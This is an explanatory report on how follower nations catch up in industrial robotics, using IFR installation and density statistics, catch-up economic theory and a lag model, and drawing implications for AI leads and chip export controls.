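# How Quickly Follower Nations Catch Up in Robotics, and What That Implies for Leads and Hardware Controls in AI

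## What counts as catching up in robotics?

Industrial robots are programmable mechanical arms that weld, lift, paint and assemble things in factories. Factories in China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 59% of the world's total for the year. The United States came second with almost 38,500 and Japan third with about 36,000. These figures are from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's international association. Measured by new installations, China has already passed every other country.

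Seven weeks later the IFR released another measure, robot density, which is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. China had 193, which ranked 19th in the world according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur*. South Korea had 1,066, Germany 469, Japan 452 and the United States 323. Sweden, which has fewer people than Shanghai, came fifth with 392 (Evertiq, *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige*, 2026). Neither measure covers who made the robots or who first worked out how to build them.

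Whether a country has caught up depends on the measure. American firms built the first industrial robots around 1960. Japan, South Korea and China all started later, and each has since passed the United States on at least one of the measures above. The frontier country is the one that does something best, or first, at a given time, and a follower is a country that starts later and tries to match it. Both labels apply to a particular activity and date, so a country can be both at once. In 2025 China was the frontier country in installing robots and a follower in robot density.

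### What an industrial robot is

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that has three or more programmable axes, is fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and is used in industrial automation. *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), explains these terms. An axis is a direction in which the robot can move, either along a line or around it. "Automatically controlled" means that the robot follows a stored program, unlike a remote-controlled arm. "Reprogrammable" means that an engineer can change its motions without altering its mechanics, and "multipurpose" means that it can be adapted to a different job by altering them.

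The wording determines which machines the statistics count. The IFR excludes machines that only place components on circuit boards, as well as automated warehouse storage. It counts a self-driving cart on a factory floor separately, as a service robot. If the factory bolts an arm onto the cart, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot. A country that automates mostly with single-purpose machinery will therefore look less automated in these numbers than it is.

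The body of the machine is the arm, a chain of rigid links that meet at joints. A servo motor at each joint turns it to a commanded position and holds it there. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so a precision gear called a reducer, placed between the motor and the link, converts the rotation into slow, strong and exact movement. The controller is a computer that works out how far and how fast each joint must turn for the tip of the arm to follow a path, then corrects the motion using sensors in the joints. Engineers enter the path with programming software or a handheld panel. ISO counts the arm with its motors, the controller and the means of programming as one robot, and treats the gripper or welding gun at the tip as separate.

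Small errors add up along a robot arm's chain of joints. If the joint at the base of a two-metre arm is off by a hundredth of a degree, the tip misses its target by about a third of a millimetre. This is one reason building an arm that moves is much easier than building one that a car maker will buy, and why a firm may assemble robots for years while still buying its reducers or controllers from the country it is trying to overtake.

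### Humanoid robots and embodied AI

*Humanoid Robots* (IFR, 2025) defines a humanoid as a robot with a human-like body, typically two arms with hands, two legs, a torso and a head. According to the IFR, the shape is meant for doing tasks in places made for people. Engineers usually rebuild a stretch of factory around a conventional arm, with fences and fixtures that bring each part to the same spot. A humanoid should be able to walk into a warehouse and work with what is there, but it has to balance all the time, and it can hurt someone if it falls or loses power. The IFR also reported that, as of 2025, a battery charge did not last a full working day and makers were still producing humanoids only in small numbers.

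The IFR's industrial robot statistics have no class for humanoids. They sort robots by mechanical structure (arms with rotary joints, gantries and so on, plus a class for "others"), so a country could lead the world in humanoids and its robot density would barely change.

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. The term describes what controls the machine, whereas "humanoid" describes its shape. A welding arm that repeats a stored path is an industrial robot with no embodied AI. The same arm would have embodied AI if it used a camera and a neural network to decide how to grasp unfamiliar parts. A humanoid that performs a fixed dance routine has very little embodied AI. Some of the newest control software uses vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction, such as to put a cup on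 a shelf, and output the robot's movements.

In practice, humanoids and embodied AI tend to arrive together. IFR's position paper *Humanoid Robots* argues that humanoids are well placed to automate complex tasks that robots struggle with under traditional programming. If the motions for a task can't be specified in advance, the robot needs AI to work them out as it goes.

### Adoption, production and invention

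Two countries can differ in how widely they use a technology (the adoption gap), how well their own firms make it and sell it against rivals (the production gap), and how early they reach its most advanced version (the invention gap). People who say that a country has "caught up in robotics" often have evidence about one of these gaps but draw a conclusion about another.

China shows that a country can catch up in using robots while still buying most of them from foreign firms. By 2023 it had just under 1.8 million industrial robots at work, more than any other country had ever had, according to IFR figures reported by The Robot Report, an American trade publication. Chinese robot makers sold 47% of the robots installed in China that year, up from around 28% over the previous decade. So for most of the period in which China became the world's largest user of robots, foreign firms supplied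 roughly seven of every ten robots it bought.

The production gap began to close later, but then narrowed quickly. Chinese makers outsold foreign ones in China for the first time in 2024, with 57% of the market, as Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) reported. Their share fell to 55% in 2025 because their sales grew by 15% while the whole market grew by 20%.

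Share of the home market is a rough measure of the production gap, though. It is based on the number of robots, so a small, cheap arm counts as much as a heavy one that lifts car bodies. It also leaves out foreign demand, which is why the IFR lists production, exports and imports separately from use for countries that have the data.

Singapore is a clearer case, though a less important one. IFR's *Robot Race* reports that it had 918 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2019, the highest density in the world, with three quarters of its robots in the electronics industry. Japan had 364, though it was the world's main robot-making country. A country with a large chip industry and enough money can reach the highest density by buying robots, without making many itself.

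The invention gap is the hardest of the three to measure. Nobody keeps a yearly record of when each country reached the frontier, so researchers use patents instead. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) sorts patents from 1980 to 2019 into core AI, traditional robots and robots with AI built in. Patenting in traditional robots rose gradually, while patenting in robots with AI built in took off in the early 2010s. In China, patenting in robots with AI built in moved closely with patenting in core AI over the long run, with a substantial contribution from universities and the public sector. The link was weaker in the United States.

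These patent data are decent evidence of where inventors are working and how the fields connect. They are weaker evidence of who is ahead, because patent counts don't show whose robot worked first or best, firms keep some of what they know secret, and the data stop before the current generation of robot software. The paper also notes that economists usually track robots through adoption and AI through patents, so someone who compares a country's standing in the two fields may be comparing an adoption gap with an invention gap.

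The Chinese government seems to think it has not yet caught up in invention. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes the country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 as a pivot to innovation that directs AI research towards physical applications, with robots at the centre.

### Ratios and lags

These gaps are commonly measured as either a ratio or a lag. The ratio is the leader's figure divided by the follower's, and the lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Robot density in China and the European Union can serve as an example. Interempresas reports the 2025 values and the growth since 2020 (147% in China, about 35% in the EU), from which the 2020 values can be calculated.

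| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | about 178 | 240 |
| China | about 78 | 193 |
| EU figure divided by China's | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The ratio fell by almost half in five years. The lag can be measured from the year in which the EU had a robot density of 193. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put the EU at 219 in 2023, up 5.2% from the year before, which implies about 208 in 2022. The EU had 178 in 2020, so it must have passed 193 during 2021. China is therefore about four years behind the EU average.

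Where there is no year-by-year record, the lag can be estimated from the ratio. If the leader's figure has grown at a steady rate g (in continuous terms), and R is the ratio, then

lag = ln(R) / g

Here R is 240/193, or 1.24, and g is ln(1.35)/5, or about 0.06 a year. This gives a lag of 3.6 years, close to the four years found in the record. The formula assumes steady growth, which is often a poor assumption over a decade or two.

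Under this formula, the same ratio can also mean very different lags, depending on how fast the leader's figure grows. If it doubled every year, instead of growing by about 6% as EU robot density does, a ratio of 1.24 would be a lag of less than four months. A modest shortfall can therefore take years to make up in a slow technology, while a follower in a fast one can be far behind in absolute terms but only a few months behind in time. Whether the gap is growing can also depend on how it is measured. If leader and follower both double every year and the follower is one year behind, the ratio stays at two and the lag stays at one year, but the absolute difference doubles annually.

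A lag describes the past, so a four-year lag doesn't mean that catching up will take four years. China's density has been growing by about 20% a year, and if China's and the EU's trends both continued, China would pass the EU average in less than two years. A lag also has no single value when the leader's density falls. Singapore's density was 918 in 2019 and 873 in 2025, so a country with 900 today would be ahead of Singapore's current level but at least six years behind its peak.

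Another weakness of density is that it depends on the number of workers as much as the number of robots. The IFR ranked China third in the world on 2023 figures. Its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* ranks China 22nd on 2024 figures, which used updated Chinese labour data, even though China had more robots at work than the year before.

A ratio makes little sense for the invention gap, so the natural unit is the lag, meaning the time from when the leader first did something to when the follower first matched it.

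### Two assumptions about AI

Governments now make plans around being ahead in AI. Guidetti and colleagues describe the American action plan of 2025 as an attempt to secure competitive advantage through private-sector leadership, deregulation and capital, and China's as a state-coordinated one that aims at technological sovereignty. Policy of the American kind leans on two assumptions, which are separate even though people usually hold them together:

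- A lead in advanced AI lasts. The country that is ahead will stay ahead for long enough that the lead is worth a great deal.
- Hardware controls make it last. If the leader denies followers the best chips and other critical hardware, its lead will last longer than it otherwise would.

How long a lead needs to be depends on what it is for. Six months might be plenty for a developer that wants time to test a dangerous model before a rival releases its own, but it would be of little use to a defence ministry that needs years to buy and field equipment. It also matters whether the lead is in invention or adoption. A country could train the most capable model a few months before its rival and still be several years behind in putting such models to work in factories.

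The assumption about controls is harder to test because it concerns what would have happened without them. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. If Chinese developers are still behind, they might have been behind anyway, and if they catch up, they might have done so sooner without the controls, so neither outcome shows whether the controls worked. Judging that requires some idea of how fast followers normally catch up, and robotics is a reasonable place to look because it has several followers and decades of counts.

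An export control, a rule against selling a good abroad, may also widen one gap while narrowing another. It widens the adoption gap at once, because factories or laboratories in the follower country can no longer buy the best product. But it also gives the follower's own makers customers who would otherwise have bought from the leader, and those customers' money and complaints are much of what a young industry needs to improve. An import restriction, a rule against bringing a foreign good in, protects the leader's firms from the follower's products in the leader's own market, but leaves the follower free to buy, build and sell everywhere else.

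## What does catch-up theory predict?

Since the 1950s, economists and economic historians have studied how fast followers catch up and what stops them, mostly with steel, cars and electronics in mind. Nearly all of them think a country gains something by starting behind. They disagree about what it must already be able to do to benefit, and about whether the process ends in a permanent gap or a new leader.

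### The advantage of being behind

Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that countries that industrialise late do so differently from earlier ones, and often faster. Latecomers can adopt inventions that others have already developed. The more inventions there are to adopt, the bigger the possible jump, so he expected the most backward countries to grow in sudden spurts, with large plants and an emphasis on heavy industry. He considered Marx only half right that the industrially advanced country shows the less developed one its future. Germany did broadly follow England's path in the later nineteenth century, but with these differences in speed and character.

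Something has to start the growth spurt. England's early factories were small enough for their owners to finance. Germany's needed far more capital at once, which its big banks supplied. In Russia, where banks were too weak to do this, the state raised the money through taxes. The more backward the country, the more centralised and coercive the institution that made up for what it lacked. So the theory predicts how fast a follower will grow once growth starts, but not when it will start. The theory has lasted well. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, thought sophisticated courses in political economy rarely left it out. Its main limit, according to Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, is that it covers only mature technologies, which a latecomer can buy as standard machines.

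Moses Abramovitz, an economist at Stanford, explained where a follower's advantage comes from. If the leader replaces a twenty-year-old machine that was the best available when it was new, the best current model brings twenty years of progress. A follower's twenty-year-old machine may have been fifteen years out of date when the factory bought it, so the same replacement brings thirty-five. Catching up should therefore slow down as the follower runs out of outdated machines to replace.

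Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, tested catch-up theory using output per hour worked in 16 countries from 1870 to 1979. Countries that started lower grew faster, with a rank correlation of −0.97, where −1 would mean that the order of growth rates exactly reversed the order of starting levels. The spread in output per hour among the 15 countries other than the United States, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.5 to 0.15. Errors in the old data could produce some of the correlation, since a country whose starting level is underestimated will appear to have grown faster than it did. However, random errors of similar size at both dates would not shrink the spread. A more serious weakness, which Abramovitz acknowledged, is that all 16 countries had successfully industrialised, so the sample leaves out the countries that never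 caught up.

The convergence was also mostly among the followers. The average follower made no net gain on the United States in more than a century. The gap grew by 39% between 1938 and 1950 and then narrowed quickly for about 25 years. Abramovitz attributed the long American lead partly to the kind of technology available, which worked best with large markets and plentiful raw materials. The United States had both, and a small country with few minerals could not get the same results from the same methods.

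A follower also needs what Abramovitz called social capability, meaning roughly an educated workforce and experience of organising and financing large firms. A country's prospects for fast growth are best when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced", as Germany and Japan were in 1945. The trouble with the concept, he admitted, is that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it", so it's easy to say after the fact that a country that failed to catch up must have lacked it.

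Abramovitz distinguished a follower's potential to catch up from the pace at which it realises that potential. The pace depends on factors such as trade, foreign investment and other channels through which knowledge spreads. Export controls affect the pace. In his account, a country that can't realise its potential promptly keeps it and grows faster later, so part of a control's effect would be a delay followed by a rebound. However, the interruptions in his data were wars and depressions, which disrupted trade between all countries at once, so they are only a loose guide to what happens when one country cuts off another.

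### What a follower must already know

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, studied the same problem inside firms. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. They drew partly on psychology, citing an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

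If this is right, a firm has to do its own research to imitate others, because research produces new knowledge and also keeps the firm able to understand other people's. An engineer with no experience of making gears can measure every tooth of a rival's reducer and still not know which measurements matter. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy this ability by hiring experts or taking over another company, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and products, which newcomers take a long time to learn. Since nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, they tested their theory by checking whether firms spend more on research where outside knowledge is harder to learn, and broadly found that firms do.

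They also described an extreme case, which they called lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, however valuable the field becomes. It no longer understands new developments well enough to see what it is missing, and re-entry has become more expensive. This can happen to leaders too. When calculators went from electromechanical parts to electronics, several established makers left the industry.

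Abramovitz argues that followers have an advantage of backwardness, because the further behind they are, the larger the gains they can make. But Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can be too far behind to make those gains, a problem known as lockout.

### A model of the gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had already put the advantage of backwardness and the ability to learn into one equation. Let T be the level of the best technology available and A the level that the follower actually uses. T grows at a steady rate g. The follower learns in proportion to how far behind it is:

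dA/dt = φ(T − A)

The parameter φ (phi) is the speed of learning, which Nelson and Phelps assumed to rise with education. With φ = 0.1, the follower closes the gap at a rate of 10% a year, while the frontier keeps advancing.

Dividing both sides by A gives the follower's growth rate, φ(T/A − 1). The further behind it is, the faster it grows. Its position relative to the leader settles once it grows exactly as fast as the frontier, that is, when φ(T/A − 1) = g. Rearranged:

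T/A = 1 + g/φ

Putting this ratio into the lag formula used above for robot density gives the lag L in years:

L = ln(1 + g/φ) / g

The table shows both results for φ = 0.1. Growth rates are continuous, so the last row is a frontier that doubles every year.

| Growth of the frontier, g | Ratio T/A | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 69% | 7.9 | 3.0 |

So faster growth at the frontier can shorten the lag in years while widening the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's. The follower's technology is two thirds as good as the leader's in the first row and one third as good in the second, yet the follower in the second row is fewer years behind. As frontier growth approaches zero, the lag approaches its maximum of 1/φ, which is ten years here.

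A follower's early growth can mislead about where it will settle. Suppose a follower starts at a tenth of the leader's level, with g at 5% and φ at 0.1. It grows at 90% a year at first, reaches about 40% of the frontier after five years and 54% after ten, then levels off at 67%. An observer who extended the trend in year five would predict that the follower was about to take the lead, but in this model it never does.

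The effect of anything that obstructs learning can be calculated in the same way. If a control cut φ from 0.10 to 0.05 while the frontier grew at 20%, the ratio would rise from 3 to 5 and the lag from 5.5 years to 8.0. The lag would grow by less than half, even though the follower would close a given gap at half the speed, because a wider gap leaves more to learn.

These results rest on strong assumptions:

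- One number describes a country's technology.
- The frontier grows at a constant rate whatever the follower does, so competition neither spurs the leader on nor takes away the profits that pay for its research.
- φ stays the same over time, so the follower does not get better at learning.
- The follower invents nothing. It can approach the frontier but can't pass it.
- A larger gap always means faster learning.

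The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which lockout contradicts. An alternative is to set the follower's growth rate at φ(1 − A/T). The follower still grows faster when it is further behind, but never faster than φ, because there is a limit to how quickly it can absorb technology. With φ at 0.1 and a frontier growing at 5%, the frontier settles at twice the follower's level, a lag of about 14 years. With a frontier growing at 20%, the follower can grow at most 10% a year, so it keeps falling further behind, and its lag lengthens by about half a year every year. Whether a fast-moving field helps or harms a follower depends on whether its learning keeps up as the gap widens, which neither equation can establish.

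Nelson and Phelps also gave a simpler version in which the follower always uses the technology that was best a fixed number of years ago. In this version, faster progress at the frontier increases the ratio of the frontier's technology level to the follower's, but the lag in years stays the same.

### Following, skipping or creating a path

In these equations, a follower moves up the same line as the leader. Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, found that South Korean firms often did not. They measured catch-up by world market share in six industries. Makers of consumer electronics, personal computers and machine tools went through the same stages as the leaders. Makers of memory chips and cars skipped some stages. Mobile phone makers took a path of their own by adopting CDMA, a digital standard for sharing radio frequencies, before the established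 makers had settled on it. Lee and Lim counted both skipping stages and creating a new path as leapfrogging.

Their model explains which pattern an industry follows. A firm's capability depends on its effort and on what it already knows. The effort depends on how much each advance in the technology builds on the previous one, and on how easily an outsider can predict where the technology is going. If the direction is predictable, a follower can concentrate its money there.

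Keun Lee's later paper sets out what each choice costs:

- **Following the path.** Old equipment is cheap, and the leaders don't much mind selling it. But it is less productive, so the newcomer has to start at the bottom of the market.
- **Skipping a stage.** The newcomer buys the same generation of technology that the leader uses and adds lower wages, which makes it a dangerous rival. For that reason leaders may refuse to sell or license.
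- **Creating a path.** The newcomer bets on a technology that nobody has mastered. Early versions are expensive and unreliable, and the bet may fail.

Lee concludes that a country can't overtake by imitating. At some point it has to do something the leader is not doing.

An export control on the newest equipment targets stage-skipping. It does little about old equipment, and it makes path-creating more attractive by removing the main alternative. But Lee and Lim found that entry in these industries depended on collaboration with foreign companies rather than on knowledge generated at home. This was true even in the path-creating case, where Samsung worked with the American firm Qualcomm on CDMA. A control broad enough to stop such partnerships would hinder catch-up more than a product ban alone.

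Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, are the closest of the six industries to robots, and Korea's progress there was slow. Both are capital goods, used to make other things, and their makers learn a great deal from demanding customers. Korean manufacturers were reluctant to buy the early Korean tools, which were poor and imprecise, so the toolmakers got little practice on difficult jobs. When a Korean firm did develop a competitive machine, foreign makers often cut their prices, then sued over patents if the firm survived. Korea progressed through general-purpose machines, sales to other emerging economies, and later digital controls, which made some of the old mechanical skill less important.

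*Knowledge Transfer between Users and Producers in the Accumulation of Technological Capability* (2005) tracked the movement of workers and product-development knowledge in the Korean machine tool industry, and found that the firms using the tools contributed only a little to the makers' capability. The most natural reading is that Korean toolmakers lacked help from customers that their foreign rivals got, which would explain some of the delay. The finding could also mean that customers matter less than people think.

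### Why leaders lose

None of this explains why a leader with more money, experience and patents should ever fall behind. Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, attributed it to windows of opportunity, which are changes that let a latecomer enter on better terms than usual. They distinguished three kinds:

- A new technology can make the leader's accumulated skill less useful, as digital electronics did to Japanese firms that had led in analogue.
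- Demand can change, through a boom in the latecomer's home market, a new group of customers, or a recession that lowers the cost of entry.
- A government can tilt the field with subsidies, standards or restrictions on foreign firms.

The follower still has to respond, and it can do so only if it has already built up capability. Low wages may get a country into an industry, but they don't make it the leader. The leader often responds badly. A new technology usually starts out worse and more expensive than the old one, so the firm that is best at the old one has the least reason to switch. Motorola, the pioneer of mobile phones, kept investing heavily in analogue handsets as digital standards spread, and lost the lead to Nokia. Lee and Malerba concede that such a decision can be reasonable at the time and look like a mistake only later.

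Steel shows how long such a cycle can take. Lee and Ki (2017), in *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry*, put the shift of leadership from the United States to Japan in 1980, and the Korean firm POSCO passed Nippon Steel in output in 1998. In mobile phones, Samsung and Apple in turn displaced Nokia when smartphones arrived.

Leadership doesn't always change hands. Lee and Malerba describe followers that stall partway, such as the Irish software industry, and industries where old and new leaders share the market, such as wine. Sometimes the old leader comes back, and sometimes a leader keeps its position, as Samsung has in memory chips since the late 1990s. Lee and Malerba expect leaders to stay ahead where each advance builds on earlier ones, entry is expensive and the buyers are not ordinary consumers, and they mention capital goods as an example. Robots fit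 that description, so on this theory the leading robot makers should be harder to displace than the leading phone makers.

In *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*, Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) simulated all of these outcomes by varying how disruptive the new technology was, how strongly firms stuck to the old one, and how capable the leaders were at the start. Binz et al. (2020) compared four clean-technology industries and found that the speed of early changes in leadership differed considerably between them.

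Windows of opportunity, like social capability, are hard to use for forecasting because they are much easier to identify after a follower has taken advantage of them. Leadership had changed in most of the six sectors Lee and Malerba studied, and a fair test would also need to include new technologies and demand booms that left the leader in place. The theory is more useful as a guide to what to watch. If the technology is stable, demand is steady and no government is intervening, a follower is more likely to close the gap gradually but not completely, much as in the Nelson-Phelps model.

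### Arrival and spread

Lee and Malerba measure catch-up by market share, so their theory is about the production gap. Records of the adoption gap go back much further. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with wide variation, and newer technologies arrived faster. The 45-year average overstates the lag behind the leader because it includes the time when even the inventing country had barely begun to use the technology.

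Newer technologies have arrived faster, which fits the Nelson-Phelps prediction that lags shrink when the frontier speeds up. They would also have arrived faster if the catch-up rate φ had risen because of telephones, air freight, multinational firms and better schools, and these data can't easily separate the two explanations.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated late arrival from low use, which a single lag combines. The curve of a technology's spread over time has a similar shape in most countries, but it is shifted to the right where the technology arrived late and down where people use less of it even in the long run. Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries has narrowed, with technologies now reaching poor countries much sooner than they used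 to, while the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown. In their model, late arrival accounts for a good part of the income gap that opened up in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounts for the gap that opened up in the twentieth.

Personal computers are an example on a smaller scale. Spain had about as many per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a 13-year lag, even though they had been on sale in both countries for most of that time. The year a country installs its first robot is similarly uninformative, and density is the better measure.

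In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that most widely spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. Ding considers this more important than dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits, which is the common explanation of how countries rise. In Ding's account, the spread takes decades and depends less on a few outstanding laboratories than on training large numbers of ordinary engineers and connecting them with firms.

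The evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had more people with practical mechanical skills than its rivals. Around 1900 Germany led in chemistry, but American factories adopted machine-made interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and the United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

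A country's share of robot invention can differ quite sharply from its share of robot use. Andreoni, Frattini and Prodi calculated in *Getting robots in ‘our own hands’* (2024) that China had 31.3% of the world's industrial robots in 2020 but had filed only 11.1% of the international patent applications for them between 2007 and 2018. Japan had 12.4% of the robots and 30.7% of the applications. If Ding is right, the robots in use matter more for economic power than the patents. However, a country's share of the world's robots is a poor measure of how widely it has spread them. On the updated labour data, China's robot density in 2025 was less than half of Japan's (193 against 452).

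The main objection to Ding is that some technologies give an advantage to whoever has them first, before they spread. In 1945 the United States changed the balance of power with two atomic bombs. People who expect advanced AI to be like this usually have in mind cyberattacks, or AI that speeds up research on its own successors. If AI did speed up that research, the frontier's growth rate would depend on who holds the frontier, and the Nelson-Phelps model assumes it does not. We can't tell from Ding's cases whether the objection is right. Computers come closest to a technology that helps to improve itself, since engineers use them to design better ones, and American leadership in computers did not stop Japanese firms from taking the lead in memory chips. But the objection is about AI that does most of the work of designing its successor, and computers in the 1980s did only a small part of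 that work.

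## How fast have factories adopted robots, and can the counts be trusted?

The world's factories installed about 254,000 industrial robots in 2015 and about 603,000 in 2025. China accounts for more than four fifths of the increase. Its annual installations rose from 69,000 to 354,000, an average of 18% a year, while those in the rest of the world grew by about 3% a year.

The table shows yearly installations and the operational stock, the estimated number of industrial robots in use. The 2015 figures come from the IFR's 2016 yearbook, most later figures come from IFR releases, and Germany's 2025 figure comes from dpa-AFX's *Autoindustrie bremst Robotik-Ausbau in Deutschland* (2026). Some 2024 figures are calculated from the 2025 figure and the yearly change.

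| | Installed 2015 | Installed 2024 | Installed 2025 | Stock, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69,000 | 295,000 | 354,000 | about 2,000,000 |
| United States | 28,000 | 34,000 | 38,500 | about 390,000 |
| Japan | 35,000 | 45,000 | 36,200 | about 450,000 |
| South Korea | 38,000 | 30,600 | 30,000 | about 400,000 |
| Germany | 20,000 | 27,000 | 24,800 | about 280,000 |
| India | 2,000 | 9,000 | 10,500 | about 50,000 |
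| World | 254,000 | 542,000 | 603,000 | about 4,600,000 |

Outside China, robot installations rise and fall with car makers' investment plans. Brazil's rose by 38% in 2025 because its car industry bought three times as many robots as the year before, which IFR thinks was probably because Chinese car companies were building there. South Korea has installed around 31,000 a year since 2019 and expects more when new car plants open in 2027 and 2028. A single year's ranking therefore doesn't mean much. For example, the United States overtook Japan in 2025 partly because Japanese installations fell by 19%.

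India had the fastest growth of the six, at 27% a year between 2020 and 2025, but it started from a very small base. At 2025 rates, Chinese factories install as many robots in eleven days as Indian factories do in a year.

In China, robot buying has spread beyond electronics and car making. Electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025 and car makers 78,900, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Metal and machinery firms installed 78,700, up 44% in a year. In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that electronics and car makers usually adopt robots first because robots pay off where tasks repeat, the surroundings are predictable, volumes are large, the work needs precision and the firm can afford the machines.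 They also report that installations in China's food and beverage industry grew by 86% in 2024, though from a low level.

### How the IFR counts robots

The IFR bases its figures on sales reported by robot suppliers, not on counts inside factories. It combines these reports with statistics from national robotics associations, including those of China, Japan, South Korea and North America, as Müller explains.

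The IFR estimates the number of robots in use from sales by assuming that every robot works for 12 years and then leaves the factory, so the stock at the end of 2025 is the sum of installations from 2014 to 2025. The world totals fit this rule. Factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, but the stock rose by only a little over 400,000, or 9%, to 5 million. The IFR therefore treated about 190,000 robots as retired, which is close to the 178,000 or so that factories installed in 2013.

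Actual scrapping is much harder to observe. South Korea has about 400,000 industrial robots in use but no waste category for them, according to 설 (2026), *40만대 로봇, 수명 다하면 어디로?* ("Where do 400,000 robots go when they wear out?"), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Dismantlers sort old robots into motors, cables and scrap metal, leaving no record that a robot was scrapped. The article assumes that factories replace robots after 7 to 10 years.

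If robots last ten years rather than twelve, the leaders lose a larger share of their stock than China does, because more of their robots are old. Removing the robots installed in 2013 and 2014 would cut China's stock at the end of 2024 by about 5% and Germany's by about 14%. Germany's robot density would then be about 2.4 times China's instead of 2.7 times.

Some of the reported sales may also never have happened. Local governments in China subsidise robot purchases. Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of robots from local makers in 2014, and Tianjin introduced discounts for first-time buyers of local robots in 2018. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that these subsidies give firms a reason to exaggerate their purchases, and that robot start-ups have a reason to inflate their sales to impress customers. Because the IFR collects its data from sellers, a seller's false claim could enter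 its counts, but a buyer's would not do so directly.

They don't estimate how common this is, but we can calculate how much it could matter. Foreign suppliers, who have nothing to gain from subsidies for local robots, sold 159,000 robots in China in 2025, 27% more than the year before. Chinese makers reported selling 195,000. If one in five of those were fictitious, Chinese factories would still have installed about 315,000 robots, eight times as many as American factories.

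The IFR's count of robots in China is more cautious than the Chinese government's. China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 556,000 industrial robots produced in 2024, nearly twice as many as the IFR says factories installed there. Exports and the bureau's looser definition of a robot probably explain a good part of the difference.

### The revision of China's density

So the robot counts seem decent, at least for comparisons as lopsided as China's with America's. Robot density is less reliable because it also depends on labour statistics, which have turned out to be much worse than the robot statistics. The table gives density as the IFR first published it for each year.

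| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 531 | 868 | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Germany | 301 | 346 | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 305 | 364 | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 176 | 228 | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 49 | 187 | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 69 | 113 | 162 | 132 | 152 |

(The IFR's releases on density don't give a figure for India.)

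In April 2026, the IFR switched to updated Chinese labour data, and China dropped from third to 22nd in its robot density ranking. China's published density fell from 470 for 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan, to 166 for 2024. The IFR reported that density had grown by 17% over the year, which implies about 142 for 2023 on the new basis, less than a third of the 470 it had published.

China had roughly 1.8 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies about 38 million manufacturing employees, while 142 implies about 125 million. The smaller number is close to the official count of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category in Chinese statistics that excludes private firms. The IFR had most likely been dividing all of China's robots by only part of its factory workforce. According to Interempresas, the new employment data come from China's National Economic Census.

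The corrected figures put China's robot density in 2025 at roughly the US level of 2016, a lag of about nine years. The old figures showed that China had overtaken the United States by 2021.

The revision also lowered the world average from 162 to 132. When the average rose to 152 in 2025, the IFR announced a new peak, but it is a peak only in the revised figures.

Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International welcomed the correction as better data, but said people would have to rethink how they see China as a robot power (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*).

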